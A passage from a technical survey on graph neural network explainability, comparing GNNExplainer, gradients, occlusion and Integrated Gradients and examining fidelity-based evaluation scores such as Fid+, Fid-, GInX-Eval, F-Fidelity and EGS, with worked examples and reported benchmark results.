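GNNExplainer has no unique answer in Example B, because keeping either useful edge preserves the output at half the size penalty of keeping both. Suppose the two edges' scores start at 0.6 and 0.4. They already sum to 1, so the fit cannot improve, and the penalty on scores that are not close to 0 or 1 drives the first to 1 and the second to 0. Starting at 0.4 and 0.6 gives the opposite mask. If all the scores start above 0.5 and that penalty is strong, it can push every score to 1, including that of the edge to the neighbour with the value 0.

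PGExplainer cannot break the tie in this way, because the two useful neighbours have identical embeddings.

Something similar happens on real inputs. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, ran GNNExplainer twice on a network that classifies the sentiment of sentences, with words as nodes and grammatical links as edges. The network correctly gave a positive label to a sentence saying that a film won't win any Academy Awards but will charm its audience. The first run picked out "definitely win some hearts" and the second "win academy awards". The second phrase sounds positive only because the mask left out the negation.

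Zhao and colleagues trace such results to two causes. The masked graph may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the network's output on it unreliable, or the network may reach the right label from different evidence. They add a term to the objective that keeps the network's embedding of the masked graph close to its embedding of the original, so matching the label is no longer enough.

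*NuGraph2 with Explainability* (2025) may describe the same difficulty in neutrino physics. The study jointly optimised six edge masks on a network that connects detector signals through several layers of graphs. Mask-based methods had trouble, which the paper attributes to the large redundancy among the edges, although this remains a hypothesis.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the ambiguity. It studies networks that extract an explanation while making a prediction. Their objective, preserving the label with as little of the graph as possible, is close to GNNExplainer's. Suppose a classifier answers yes if a graph contains at least one edge. In a graph with several edges, any single edge is a smallest label-preserving subgraph. That edge is sufficient for the answer but not necessary, because deleting it leaves other edges and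 the answer stays yes.

Such explanations can also fail to distinguish two models. A second classifier might answer yes only if every node has an edge. On a triangle, both classifiers answer yes and any single edge preserves both answers, so their smallest explanations are identical although their rules differ. A sufficiency-based explainer queries the model, but the answer it gets can be compatible with several rules.

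Azzolin and colleagues compare these subgraphs with a stricter kind, prime implicants, which must preserve the label no matter which part of the remaining graph is added back. In Example A, a single +1 edge gives an output of 1 and preserves the label. Adding the −1 edge back lowers the output to 0, so one positive edge is not enough under the stricter test, but the two positive edges together are. The two kinds of subgraph are the same for positive predictions when the label depends only on whether some pattern is present, such as a particular ring in a molecule.

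### When GNNExplainer reduces to the sign of a gradient

He, Rafiey and colleagues asked when the match between gradients and perturbation is more than a coincidence. They analyse networks that sum their messages and have no constant terms, with a sigmoid on the output and two classes. Their first proposition covers a network with one linear layer, such as the one in Example A. The mutual information that GNNExplainer maximises is then highest for the subgraph that contains exactly the edges with

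$$\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x_u}\cdot x_u > 0,$$

where $x_u$ holds the features of neighbour $u$ and $z_v$ is the target's output. The reason is simple. The prediction becomes more certain as the sum grows, and the sum is largest when it includes every positive term and no negative one.

Deeper networks need an extra condition, because an edge's derivative can depend on its own weight and those of other edges. The derivative must keep the same sign for every value of the edge's weight between 0 and 1. The best mask value is then 1 if the derivative is positive and 0 if it is negative. Ana's network meets this condition as long as Ben's edge has some weight, so with a small size penalty GNNExplainer keeps the edges from Ben and Dan and drops Cleo's.

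In this result, only the sign of an edge's derivative matters. An edge with a derivative of 3 and one with a derivative of 0.1 both end with a mask value of 1, so GNNExplainer loses a ranking that the edge gradients contain. He, Rafiey and colleagues suggest that this is one reason plain edge gradients beat GNNExplainer on some real datasets.

With the size penalty, an edge also has to help by more than $\alpha$ to be kept. The penalty on intermediate scores has no effect on average at the start, when the scores are around 0.5. Once the first step has moved a score up or down, this penalty pushes it further in that direction.

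The condition fails if a derivative changes sign between zero and full weight. Suppose the output depends on one edge's weight as $z = 3\omega - 2\omega^2$. At full weight ($\omega = 1$) the derivative is −1, so a rule based on the sign would drop the edge. But deleting it lowers the output from 1 to 0, and a mask optimiser would settle near $\omega = 0.75$, where the output peaks.

### Gradients and occlusion, layer by layer

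The second main result of He, Rafiey and colleagues concerns explanations that give each layer its own copy of every edge. In a linear network, the output is linear in each copy when the others are held fixed, so the layerwise edge gradient equals layerwise occlusion.

This is not true for one score per input edge, even in a linear network, because a route can use the same edge twice. In a three-layer version of Ana's network, one route runs from Ben to Ana, back to Ben and to Ana again. It uses the edge Ben→Ana in the first and third layers, so the edge's weight enters squared. If the route contributes 1 to the output, the edge's gradient along it is 2, but deleting the edge removes only 1. If each layer has its own copy of the edge, the copies in the first and third layers each have a gradient of 1, and deleting either removes 1.

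The scores are also additive within a layer, so removing any set of edges from that layer changes the output by the sum of their scores, and all the scores in the layer add up to the whole output. The exact equality does not hold with ReLU units. He, Rafiey and colleagues recover a version that holds on average by assuming that each unit is active independently with the same probability. An assumption of this kind also links random walks to trained networks.

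They find further overlaps outside these two families:

- **EiG-Search**, which ranks edges and then builds a subgraph from the ranking, uses a score that equals occlusion for a single edge when the baseline weight is 0. This holds for any GNN.
- **GOAt** splits the output into many products of weights, features and edges. Its basic scores are gradient-based walk scores, with each walk's score divided among the factors in its product.

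The same view of the computation graph as a set of routes led to a fast algorithm for finding the most relevant walk. In a test with known correct paths, the algorithm recovered 99.07% of them, compared with 91.12% for an earlier approximate method that took about as long.

### How closely the match holds in trained networks

To test the theory, He, Rafiey and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between GNNExplainer's masks and those produced by a rule they call Positive Gradients, which gives an edge 1 if its derivative is positive and 0 otherwise. Cosine similarity is 1 when two masks are proportional to each other.

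**Negative Evidence** is Example A on a larger scale. Each graph has 2,000 nodes: ten red, ten blue and the rest grey. A one-layer linear network learns to predict whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. The average similarity between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients was 0.998. Running GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as its target, and subtracting the second mask from the first, gave a signed mask with a similarity of 0.974 to the raw edge gradients.

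This experiment was close to ideal for the theory. The network had exactly the form the first proposition assumes, and He, Rafiey and colleagues switched off the penalty on intermediate scores and set the threshold for a positive gradient equal to the size penalty. In a version with three colours, the similarity was again 0.998, but the edge gradients no longer gave negative scores to neighbours of the wrong colour. With more than two classes, a network can learn the evidence for each class separately.

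**Infection** is a harder task. Its graphs have 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and a four-layer ReLU network predicts how many steps a node is from the nearest infected one. The similarity fell to 0.85, which is still substantial, but cosine similarity overstates the agreement between masks that have no negative entries. A mask that keeps every edge has a similarity of $\sqrt{s}$ to Positive Gradients, where $s$ is the share of edges with positive gradients, so it scores 0.71 if half the edges have them. Layerwise gradients and layerwise occlusion were very similar in all four layers, as the theory predicts.

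The real-data tests covered GCN, GAT and GIN networks of one to five layers on eight datasets. He, Rafiey and colleagues lowered each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recorded whether the derivative changed sign. On the five node-prediction datasets, it changed sign for only a small percentage of edges, and for slightly more in deeper networks. On the three graph-prediction datasets, it changed sign for almost all edges, so the condition behind the sign rule nearly always failed.

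GNNExplainer's masks can still resemble Positive Gradients there. In most networks, the more common flip was from positive at full weight to negative at a lower weight, and the penalties push scores towards 0 or 1. The graph-level networks also used layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's values, so the architecture may have contributed to the flips as much as the type of prediction did.

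He, Rafiey and colleagues note two limits of their analysis, which mostly concerns linear networks with two classes and considers each edge on its own, while GNNExplainer adjusts all edges at once. The second limit matters in Example B, where both useful edges have a gradient of 0 at the full graph, so Positive Gradients keeps no edges, while GNNExplainer keeps one of the two. Where the approximation holds, Positive Gradients takes much less computation, because it needs one backward pass and GNNExplainer typically needs 100 or more training steps.

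### Why no list of scores can settle it

Ancona and colleagues propose that scores should ideally satisfy Sensitivity-n, which means that removing any $n$ inputs changes the output by exactly the sum of their scores. They prove that Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and a common form of LRP satisfy this for every $n$ only if the network is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In that case all five methods return the same scores.

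In Example B, no scores for the two useful edges can match the effect of every removal. Removing either edge alone changes nothing, so each would need a score of 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the scores would need to sum to 1. Occlusion matches only the single removals, and Integrated Gradients matches only the double removal.

The pattern also appears in ordinary networks. On an image of a handwritten zero, Ancona and colleagues found that removing the pixels occlusion ranked highest lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those Integrated Gradients ranked highest caused the larger drop. Across image and text tasks, occlusion was better at finding the few most important inputs, but its scores predicted the effect of removals less well as more inputs were removed. All the methods agreed on a very shallow film-review network that behaved almost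 linearly. The experiments did not include graphs.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight methods, including plain gradients, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, all fit a linear function to the network in a neighbourhood of the input. They differ in which changed inputs make up that neighbourhood and in how they measure the fit. By the paper's "no free lunch" theorem, however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all inputs.

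In Example B, slopes of 0 for the useful edges match the network exactly near the full graph, where the output is constant. Slopes of 1 match it when the edges are weak enough that their sum stays below the ceiling. Slopes of 0.5 give the correct output for both the full and the empty graph, but predict 0.5 for a graph with one useful edge, where the real output is 1. Asking for the best explanation without specifying the neighbourhood is therefore futile, as Han and colleagues put it. Their framework does not cover Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution or Grad-CAM, which do not fit a function in this way.

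Attribution methods often disagree in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It attributes much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, and what a method puts in place of a missing feature. It recommends reporting those choices along with the scores.

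### Five notions of importance

Each method answers a definite question about an edge, and the questions cut across the families.

| Notion | Question | Methods | Answer in Example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity | Would the output move if the edge became slightly weaker? | edge gradients, Saliency (for features) | no edge matters |
| Contribution from a baseline | How much of the rise from an empty graph is due to the edge? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | half for each useful edge |
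| Effect of removal | Would the output change without the edge? | occlusion, CF-GNNExplainer | not for one edge, but it would without both useful ones |
| Sufficiency | Does the edge belong to a small part that preserves the prediction? | GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GraphMask | either useful edge is enough |
| Reachability | How close or well connected is the edge to the target? | Distance, PageRank | all three edges are equal |

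Shapley values combine two of these notions, since they include an edge's effect alone and its effect when everything else is present.

Because the methods measure different things, comparing their results can reveal something about the network. If gradients and occlusion are near 0 for a group of edges while Integrated Gradients gives them substantial scores, the evidence is probably redundant. If only the gradient is near 0, it is more likely that one strong edge has saturated the output. A mask that changes from run to run suggests that several subgraphs are sufficient, although an unstable optimisation can produce the same variation. If gradients, occlusion and Integrated Gradients give nearly the same scores, this suggests that the network is close to linear around this input, in which case the choice among the three hardly matters.

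## How are explanations scored, and do the scores treat the families fairly?

Researchers score explainers by comparing the explanation with an answer known in advance, or by removing parts of the graph and measuring how the network's output changes. Perturbation-based explainers also work by removing parts of the graph, so a removal test can resemble one method's procedure much more closely than another's.

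### Overlap with a known answer

When the pattern that determines the label is known, either because a researcher planted it or because chemists identified it, evaluators can treat an explanation as a classifier that sorts edges into important and unimportant. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks (2022)* names F1 and AUROC as the scores to use here.

F1 needs a hard mask. Precision $P$ is the share of the selected edges that belong to the known answer, recall $R$ is the share of the known answer that the explainer selected, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. AUROC uses the whole ranking and is the probability that a random edge from the known answer scores higher than a random edge outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

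Suppose that the known answer for Ana consists of the friendships Ana–Ben and Ben–Dan.

| Explainer | Ranking of the friendships | F1 of the top two | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge gradient, signed | Ana–Ben, Ben–Dan, Dan–Eve, Ana–Cleo | 1 | 1 |
| Edge gradient, absolute value | Ana–Ben, Ana–Cleo, Ben–Dan, Dan–Eve | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| PageRank | Ana–Ben, Ana–Cleo, Ben–Dan, Dan–Eve | 0.5 | 0.75 |

PageRank ties with the absolute gradient, even though it doesn't use the GNN at all. AUROC also ignores the size of the scores, so an explainer that gives every true edge 0.99 and every other edge 0.98 gets a perfect 1. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* uses F1 for this reason.

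Neither score requires running the network, so both measure plausibility. They measure faithfulness only if the network relies on the known answer, and planting a pattern in the data doesn't guarantee that the network uses it.

### Fid+, Fid- and the characterization score

Without a known answer, the usual scores are Fid+ and Fid-. Let $p(G)$ be the probability that the network gives to the label being explained when it runs on the graph $G$, and let $S$ be the explanation. Over $N$ graphs,

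$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big[p(G_i) - p(G_i \setminus S_i)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big[p(G_i) - p(S_i)\big].$$

Fid+ measures the fall in probability after the evaluator removes the explanation, so a value near 1 marks a necessary explanation. Fid- measures the fall after the evaluator removes everything else, so a value near 0 marks a sufficient one. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks (2022)* gives a characterization score that combines the two:

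$$\mathrm{charact} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Fid}_+\,(1-\mathrm{Fid}_-)}{\mathrm{Fid}_+ + (1-\mathrm{Fid}_-)}.$$

As a harmonic mean, it stays low if either part is low.

Published definitions differ in small ways that can change a ranking. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) uses signed differences, as above, while *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) uses absolute values. Ana's network, which gives ball games a probability of 0.73, shows the effect.

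| Friendships in the explanation | Probability, explanation alone | Probability, explanation removed | Fid- | Fid+ | Characterization, signed | Characterization, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben, Ben–Dan | 0.95 | 0.12 | −0.22 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Ana–Ben | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.15 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Ana–Ben, Ana–Cleo | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

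The explanation that includes Dan scores best with signed differences but worse than Ben alone with absolute values, because absolute values also penalize an explanation for making the network more confident than the full graph does. A third version replaces the probability with 1 if the network predicts the label and 0 if it doesn't. It gives the top two explanations the same perfect score.

None of these scores penalizes large explanations. Zheng and colleagues point out that large, redundant explanations usually score well on both Fid+ and Fid-, and that the whole graph can reach the optimum. Ana's whole circle gets a perfect Fid- of 0, but its Fid+ is low only because removing everything also removes Cleo's evidence against ball games.

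### Explainers that optimise the score

GNNExplainer minimises $-\log p$ on the masked graph. Anything that lowers this loss also lowers the signed Fid-, so GNNExplainer has an advantage on Fid- over methods that were not designed to lower it. PGExplainer has the same advantage. Gradients measure sensitivity at the full graph and Distance counts hops, and neither is directly related to the network's output on the explanation alone.

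The advantage shrinks if the evaluator converts the mask to a hard one, since the network then receives a graph that the optimiser never evaluated. With absolute values, it also shrinks for masks that drop opposing evidence, as the table shows.

Occlusion has a similar advantage on Fid+. If explanations may contain only one edge, no method can beat occlusion on the signed score, because occlusion picks the edge whose deletion lowers the output most. This guarantee does not hold for explanations with two or more edges.

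Redundant evidence makes Fid+ and Fid- conflict. In the fraud detector, three of the ten fraudulent neighbours are enough to bring the output to its maximum of 1. An explanation with three of them has a perfect Fid- of 0, but it also has the worst possible Fid+, 0, because the other seven keep the output at 1 when those three are removed. Its characterization score is therefore 0, while an explanation that lists all ten scores 1. A size penalty like GNNExplainer's leads to the small explanation, so here the characterization score penalizes the method despite its perfect Fid-.

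Structure-based explainers can also do well on Fid+ because, in general, it does not fall when an explanation includes irrelevant edges. Azzolin and colleagues consider a one-layer network that predicts a label for the node at the end of a chain. Only the nearest edge can affect the prediction, but an explanation containing the whole chain gets the same Fid+ as one containing that edge alone, because removing either disconnects the target node.

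For a node prediction, Distance ranks the target's own edges highest. If the evaluator selects enough top-ranked edges to include all of them, removing the selected edges isolates the target. If all the evidence also supports the prediction, Distance gets the highest possible Fid+ without any information about which neighbour mattered.

Azzolin and colleagues instead propose deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation, and they set that number from the average graph size in the dataset. If a large explanation is full of irrelevant edges, the deleted edges are usually all irrelevant, so its score falls. They tested this on explanations from GSAT, a network that selects a subgraph as it predicts. When the explanation grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the new score fell from 54 to 34, while the score from a version of Fid+ that deletes random edges from the explanation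 hardly changed (18 and 21).

### Graphs unlike anything in training

Removal scores assume that the network's output on a cut-up graph is meaningful. In MUTAG, a standard set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the accepted explanation is often a nitro group, which has two bonds. Fid- runs the network on those two bonds alone, an input unlike any training molecule. The network may misclassify this input even if it based its original prediction on the nitro group. This problem is called distribution shift, and such inputs are called out of distribution.

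Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, demonstrate it on MUTAG. The network's internal representations of explanations cut from toxic molecules lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and the network labelled these valid toxic fragments non-toxic. Their faithfulness score, which is 1 minus the absolute Fid-, also gave implausible rankings:

- On BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset, random edge scores came first.
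- On MNISTbin, which consists of digit images turned into graphs, the winner was "Inverse", a deliberately bad explainer that gives the highest scores to the edges outside the known answer.
- On all datasets but one, the known answer itself scored only about 0.5.

Distribution shift affects the families unequally. GNNExplainer trains its mask on altered graphs and can exploit the network's errors on them. A gradient is computed on the original graph, which is in distribution, but the evaluator then scores it on altered graphs.

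### GInX-Eval: fine-tune, then test

GInX-Eval deals with the shift by adapting the network. For each fraction $t$ from 10% upwards, the evaluator removes the explainer's top-ranked edges from all training and test graphs, continues training the network on the reduced training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs:

$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \mathrm{TestAcc}(t).$$

A high score means that the network could not recover the label from the remaining edges. A second score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to losses that come early:

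$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\dots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big[\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1) - \mathrm{GInX}(t)\big].$$

An accuracy loss of 0.4 adds 0.4 to EdgeRank if it occurs in the first 10% of edges, but only 0.2 if it occurs between 50% and 60%.

The procedure passed a basic check on a synthetic dataset in which a house or a grid pattern determines the label. Removing the true pattern cut accuracy sharply after 10% of the edges were gone, while removing Inverse's edges did not lower it. Without fine-tuning, removing Inverse's edges also lowered accuracy, so that drop came from the distribution shift.

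On six datasets, random edges were more informative than those chosen by Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion or PGExplainer. GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer scored about the same as random edges and the ground-truth explanations. On the same data, the ordinary faithfulness score had ranked the gradient methods and Occlusion above GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, so changing the score reversed the comparison between families.

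This is weak evidence against gradient methods, though. On every dataset except Benzene, removing random edges did about as much damage as removing the known correct explanation, so the test can't do much to distinguish explainers that fall between the two. Random removal is also unusually destructive here, since losing one edge can break a pattern that the network needs whole.

Fine-tuning also changes the network under study. If ten neighbours each prove fraud and the explainer finds three of them, the fine-tuned network learns to use the other seven, and the correct explanation scores poorly. GInX-Eval therefore measures whether other information in the data can replace the removed edges. This is useful for checking a known answer, but it doesn't measure what the original network relied on.

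### Robust Fidelity and F-Fidelity

Zheng and colleagues leave the network alone and make smaller changes to the graph. Let $E_\alpha(\cdot)$ be a random sample that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$. Their robust scores average over many samples:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(G) - p(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(G) - p(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S))\big].$$

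With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, the robust scores equal the ordinary ones. Zheng and colleagues use $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$. For a molecule with 30 bonds and a two-bond explanation, the robust Fid- runs the network on about 27 bonds instead of 2. The robust Fid+ removes each of the two bonds with probability 0.1, so 81% of the samples leave the molecule unchanged and only the other 19% are informative.

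One test of the scores starts with known correct explanations, deletes some of their true edges and adds some false ones. Fid+ should fall steadily as the edit distance from the correct explanation grows, so its ideal rank correlation with that distance is −1.

| Dataset | GCN, ordinary Fid+ | GCN, robust Fid+ | GIN, ordinary Fid+ | GIN, robust Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
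| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The ordinary Fid+ had the wrong sign in four of the eight settings, and the robust version had the wrong sign in one. All the fidelity scores failed for GIN on Tree-Grid, possibly because GIN did not generalise well there.

The improvement is large, but the table shows only that the robust score detects missing true edges, because Zheng and colleagues computed each correlation at a fixed level of added false edges. Azzolin and colleagues later proved that scores based on random deletion from the explanation are insensitive to irrelevant edges. Robust Fid+ therefore corrects much of the error caused by distribution shift but still doesn't penalise explanations for including irrelevant edges.

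Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) argue in *F-Fidelity* that even a few missing edges can confuse a fragile network, so they combine fine-tuning with random removal. Earlier work on images retrained the network on inputs with parts removed by the explainer, which leaks information because the pattern of removal can reveal the class. For example, if an explainer removes a five-edge ring from every graph of one class and a twelve-edge grid from every graph of the other, the retrained network can learn the label from the number of edges left, which makes a good explainer look bad. GInX-Eval can leak information in the same way because its fine-tuning also uses the explainer's choices.

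F-Fidelity avoids the leak by fine-tuning once, on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fraction $\beta$. At test time the evaluator never removes more than that fraction. For an input with $n$ elements and an explanation of size $s$, the removal rate within the explanation is

$$\alpha^+ = \min\!\left(\alpha^+_{\text{orig}},\; \frac{\beta n}{s}\right).$$

If a graph has 100 edges, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the explanation has 50 edges, a planned removal rate of 50% falls to 20%, or ten of the explanation's edges. In its developers' tests, F-Fidelity ranked deliberately degraded explainers more accurately than earlier scores did. Those tests used images, time series and text, so they are only indirect evidence for graphs.

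### Training with the explanation

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, turn distribution shift into the test itself. They train a new network with a penalty on its gradients for nodes outside the explanation, which pushes it to rely on the nodes inside. They then measure its accuracy on graphs that differ systematically from the training graphs, for instance heavier molecules. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the relative gain over a network trained without the penalty:

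$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{\mathrm{Perf}(\text{guided}) - \mathrm{Perf}(\text{baseline})}{\mathrm{Perf}(\text{baseline})} \times 100\%.$$

If guidance raises accuracy on the shifted graphs from 0.70 to 0.77, the EGS is 10%.

The study covered 11,200 networks trained on two synthetic and two molecular datasets, with four architectures and eight explainers. In the main results, which use GAT, guidance from the known answer improved accuracy on every dataset, by 0.01% to 10.58%. This guidance also beat every explainer in the two highlighted comparisons. On the mutagenicity molecules, most explainers helped a little, but Input×Gradient made the network worse under two of the four shifts.

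Several features of the procedure make the comparison harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues reduce each explainer's scores to its most common connected subgraph and mark every match in the data. On the synthetic triangles, that subgraph was often a three-node path, which occurs almost everywhere. All the nodes then counted as important, so the penalty had no effect and many explainers got exactly 0. Zhang and colleagues also report the best result among the shifted test sets, which makes gains look larger. With GIN, guidance from the known answer lowered accuracy in two cases.

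EGS also concerns the data more than the trained network. If a network has learned to recognise mutagens by an irrelevant feature, a faithful explainer will highlight that feature, and a model trained on its explanations should generalise badly. A low EGS can therefore mean that the explanations accurately reflected a bad model. The score is suitable for learning chemistry from explanations but not for debugging a network.

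### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

In networks that weight messages by degree or attention, none of the removal scores specify whether to recompute the weights after removing edges. Suppose a node has three neighbours whose messages are 5, 2 and 2, each with weight 1/3, so the result is 3. If the evaluator removes the two edges that carry the 2s, the result is 5/3 if the remaining weight stays at 1/3, and 5 if it is recomputed as 1.

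- Structural deletion takes the edges out and recomputes the weights. The surviving neighbour's weight becomes 1, and the result rises to 5.
- Message suppression sets the two messages to zero and keeps the weights. The surviving neighbour's weight stays at 1/3, and the result falls to 1.67.

The same explanation has opposite effects on the output, depending on the kind of removal. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two kinds of removal always give the same output if, in every layer, extra zero messages never change the aggregate and the weights of the surviving messages don't depend on which other edges exist. GIN meets both conditions. GCN and GATv2 fail the condition on weights, and a network that takes a plain mean fails the one on zeros, because a zero message still counts in the denominator.

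In the first layer of a network that sums weighted messages, the difference at node $v$ is

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u\ \text{surviving}} \big(c^{\text{after}}_{uv} - c^{\text{before}}_{uv}\big)\, m_{uv},$$

where $m_{uv}$ is the message from $u$ and $c_{uv}$ is its weight. The removed edges contribute nothing to the difference. In the example, it is $(1 - 1/3)\cdot 5 = 3.33$.

Integrated Gradients rankings of edges come in two matching versions, depending on whether the edge weights enter before or after the normalisation. Di Mauro and colleagues tested both versions under both kinds of removal on nine datasets. They trained 40 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, with ten random seeds at each of four depths. For each ranking they removed the top 10% to 50% of the directed edges and computed the area under the curve of the output's fall:

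$$F = \int_0^{0.5} \big[z(G) - z(G \text{ without the top fraction } q)\big]\, dq.$$

For GIN, the predicted class's score differed by less than 0.00001 between the two kinds of removal, as the theory requires. Excluding one dataset on which the classifiers had learned almost nothing left eleven combinations with GCN or GATv2. In nine of them, each ranking won under its matching kind of removal. The table shows three of these nine and both exceptions. A positive number means that the matching ranking won.

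| Dataset and network | Lead of the matching ranking under deletion | Lead of the matching ranking under suppression |
|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 |

A benchmark that deletes edges and one that silences messages can rank two versions of Integrated Gradients in opposite orders, even though both versions explain the same network.

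The pattern was weaker for GNNExplainer. PyTorch Geometric's version applies its mask to the messages after normalisation, and Di Mauro and colleagues added a version that applies it before. Each mask did better under its own kind of removal in only four of the 11 combinations. Repeated runs on the same graph often disagreed, so Di Mauro and colleagues call this part exploratory. They also tested the PyTorch Geometric ranking alone. Its area clearly differed between the two kinds of removal in seven combinations, and was larger under suppression in five and under deletion in two. The choice of removal therefore affects GNNExplainer's score too, but not always in the same direction.

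### Faithfulness scores that disagree

Deletion and suppression are two of many possible alterations. Azzolin and colleagues show that most faithfulness scores fit one template. For sufficiency, the evaluator keeps the explanation $S$, alters the rest of the graph at random, and averages the change in the output:

$$\mathrm{Suf}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_S}\big[d\big(p(\cdot \mid G),\, p(\cdot \mid G')\big)\big].$$

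Here $p_S$ is a distribution over altered graphs that still contain $S$, and $d$ measures the change in the model's output. Fid- removes everything outside $S$, while its robust version removes a random part of it. Another score sets the remaining features to zero and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence as $d$. To test necessity, the evaluator alters the explanation and keeps the rest of the graph.

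Azzolin and colleagues prove that these scores are not interchangeable. Depending on the network and the graph, replacing one distribution of alterations with another can shift the score by the full range of $d$. In an experiment with three networks that extract their own explanations, LECI ranked above GSAT (81 to 78) when the alterations included swapping in the remainder of another graph, but below it (82 to 84) when the evaluator only deleted random edges. These margins are small, but benchmarks often rank explainers on similar ones.

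They also question perfect faithfulness as a goal. An explanation is strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. An injective network never maps different neighbourhoods to the same state. For such a network, the only strictly faithful explanation of a node prediction is everything within message-passing range of the node, and for a graph prediction it is the whole graph. That explanation doesn't depend on the learned weights, so a structure-based method could find it by counting hops. Explanations therefore have to give up some faithfulness to be small enough to be useful.

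### Can the scores catch a false explanation?

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* tests the scores on deliberately wrong explanations. It uses self-explaining networks, in which one part selects a subgraph and another part predicts the label from it. In one dataset, each graph has red and blue nodes, and the label depends on which colour is more common. Every graph also has one green and one violet node, which carry no information about the label.

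Networks were trained to present the green node as the explanation for one label and the violet node for the other. The part of the network that selects the explanation counts the red and blue nodes, then encodes the result in its choice of green or violet. Accuracy stayed between 99% and 100%, but the explanations left out the red and blue nodes that decided the label. Networks were also trained to give similar false explanations on three real datasets, such as background pixels for digit images.

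A good score should reject them. The table shows how often each score did so for GSAT, with up to 50 altered graphs per explanation.

| Dataset | Fid- | Fid+ | Robust Fid- | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12% | 15% | 11% | 49% |
| Digit images | 65% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| MUTAG | 21% | 5% | 70% | 94% |
| Movie-review sentences | 51% | 19% | 14% | 62% |

The green node passes Fid- because a graph containing only this node has no red or blue nodes, and the network gives a tie the same label as a red majority. It passes the robust Fid- because deleting random edges doesn't change the number of red or blue nodes.

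EST (Extension Sufficiency Test), the new score in the last column, adds parts of the original graph back to the explanation, in any combination, and takes the largest change in the output:

$$\mathrm{EST}(S, G) = \max_{S \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(p(\cdot \mid G),\, p(\cdot \mid G')\big).$$

This is a sampled version of the test for prime implicants. It is strict and can reject a faithful explanation because one altered graph is out of distribution. It also doesn't detect irrelevant edges in an explanation that contains the relevant ones.

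The experiment used self-explaining networks, whose explanations can carry a hidden code. Post-hoc explainers cannot pass information this way, but evaluators score them with the same Fid+ and Fid-, so the failure of these scores matters for post-hoc methods too.

### What a fair comparison must state

Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting, with every fidelity result, the kind of removal, the output the evaluator uses, the label being explained, and the unit removed. Their data show that each of the less obvious choices can change a conclusion.

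The measured output can be the raw class score (logit), its margin over the other classes, or the probability, and the choice can change the result. For BA-2Motifs with GCN, matching the ranking to the removal helped on the probability but made no reliable difference overall on the logit. When GNNExplainer and SubgraphX gave equally large explanations of a GCN's mutagenicity predictions, removing GNNExplainer's edges flipped the prediction 7.2 percentage points more often than removing SubgraphX's. The fall in probability differed by only 0.03, and the fall in the logit did not differ reliably.

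Edges can be removed one direction at a time or as whole connections. When Di Mauro and colleagues removed both directions of each connection together, the matching ranking won in all 11 combinations instead of nine.

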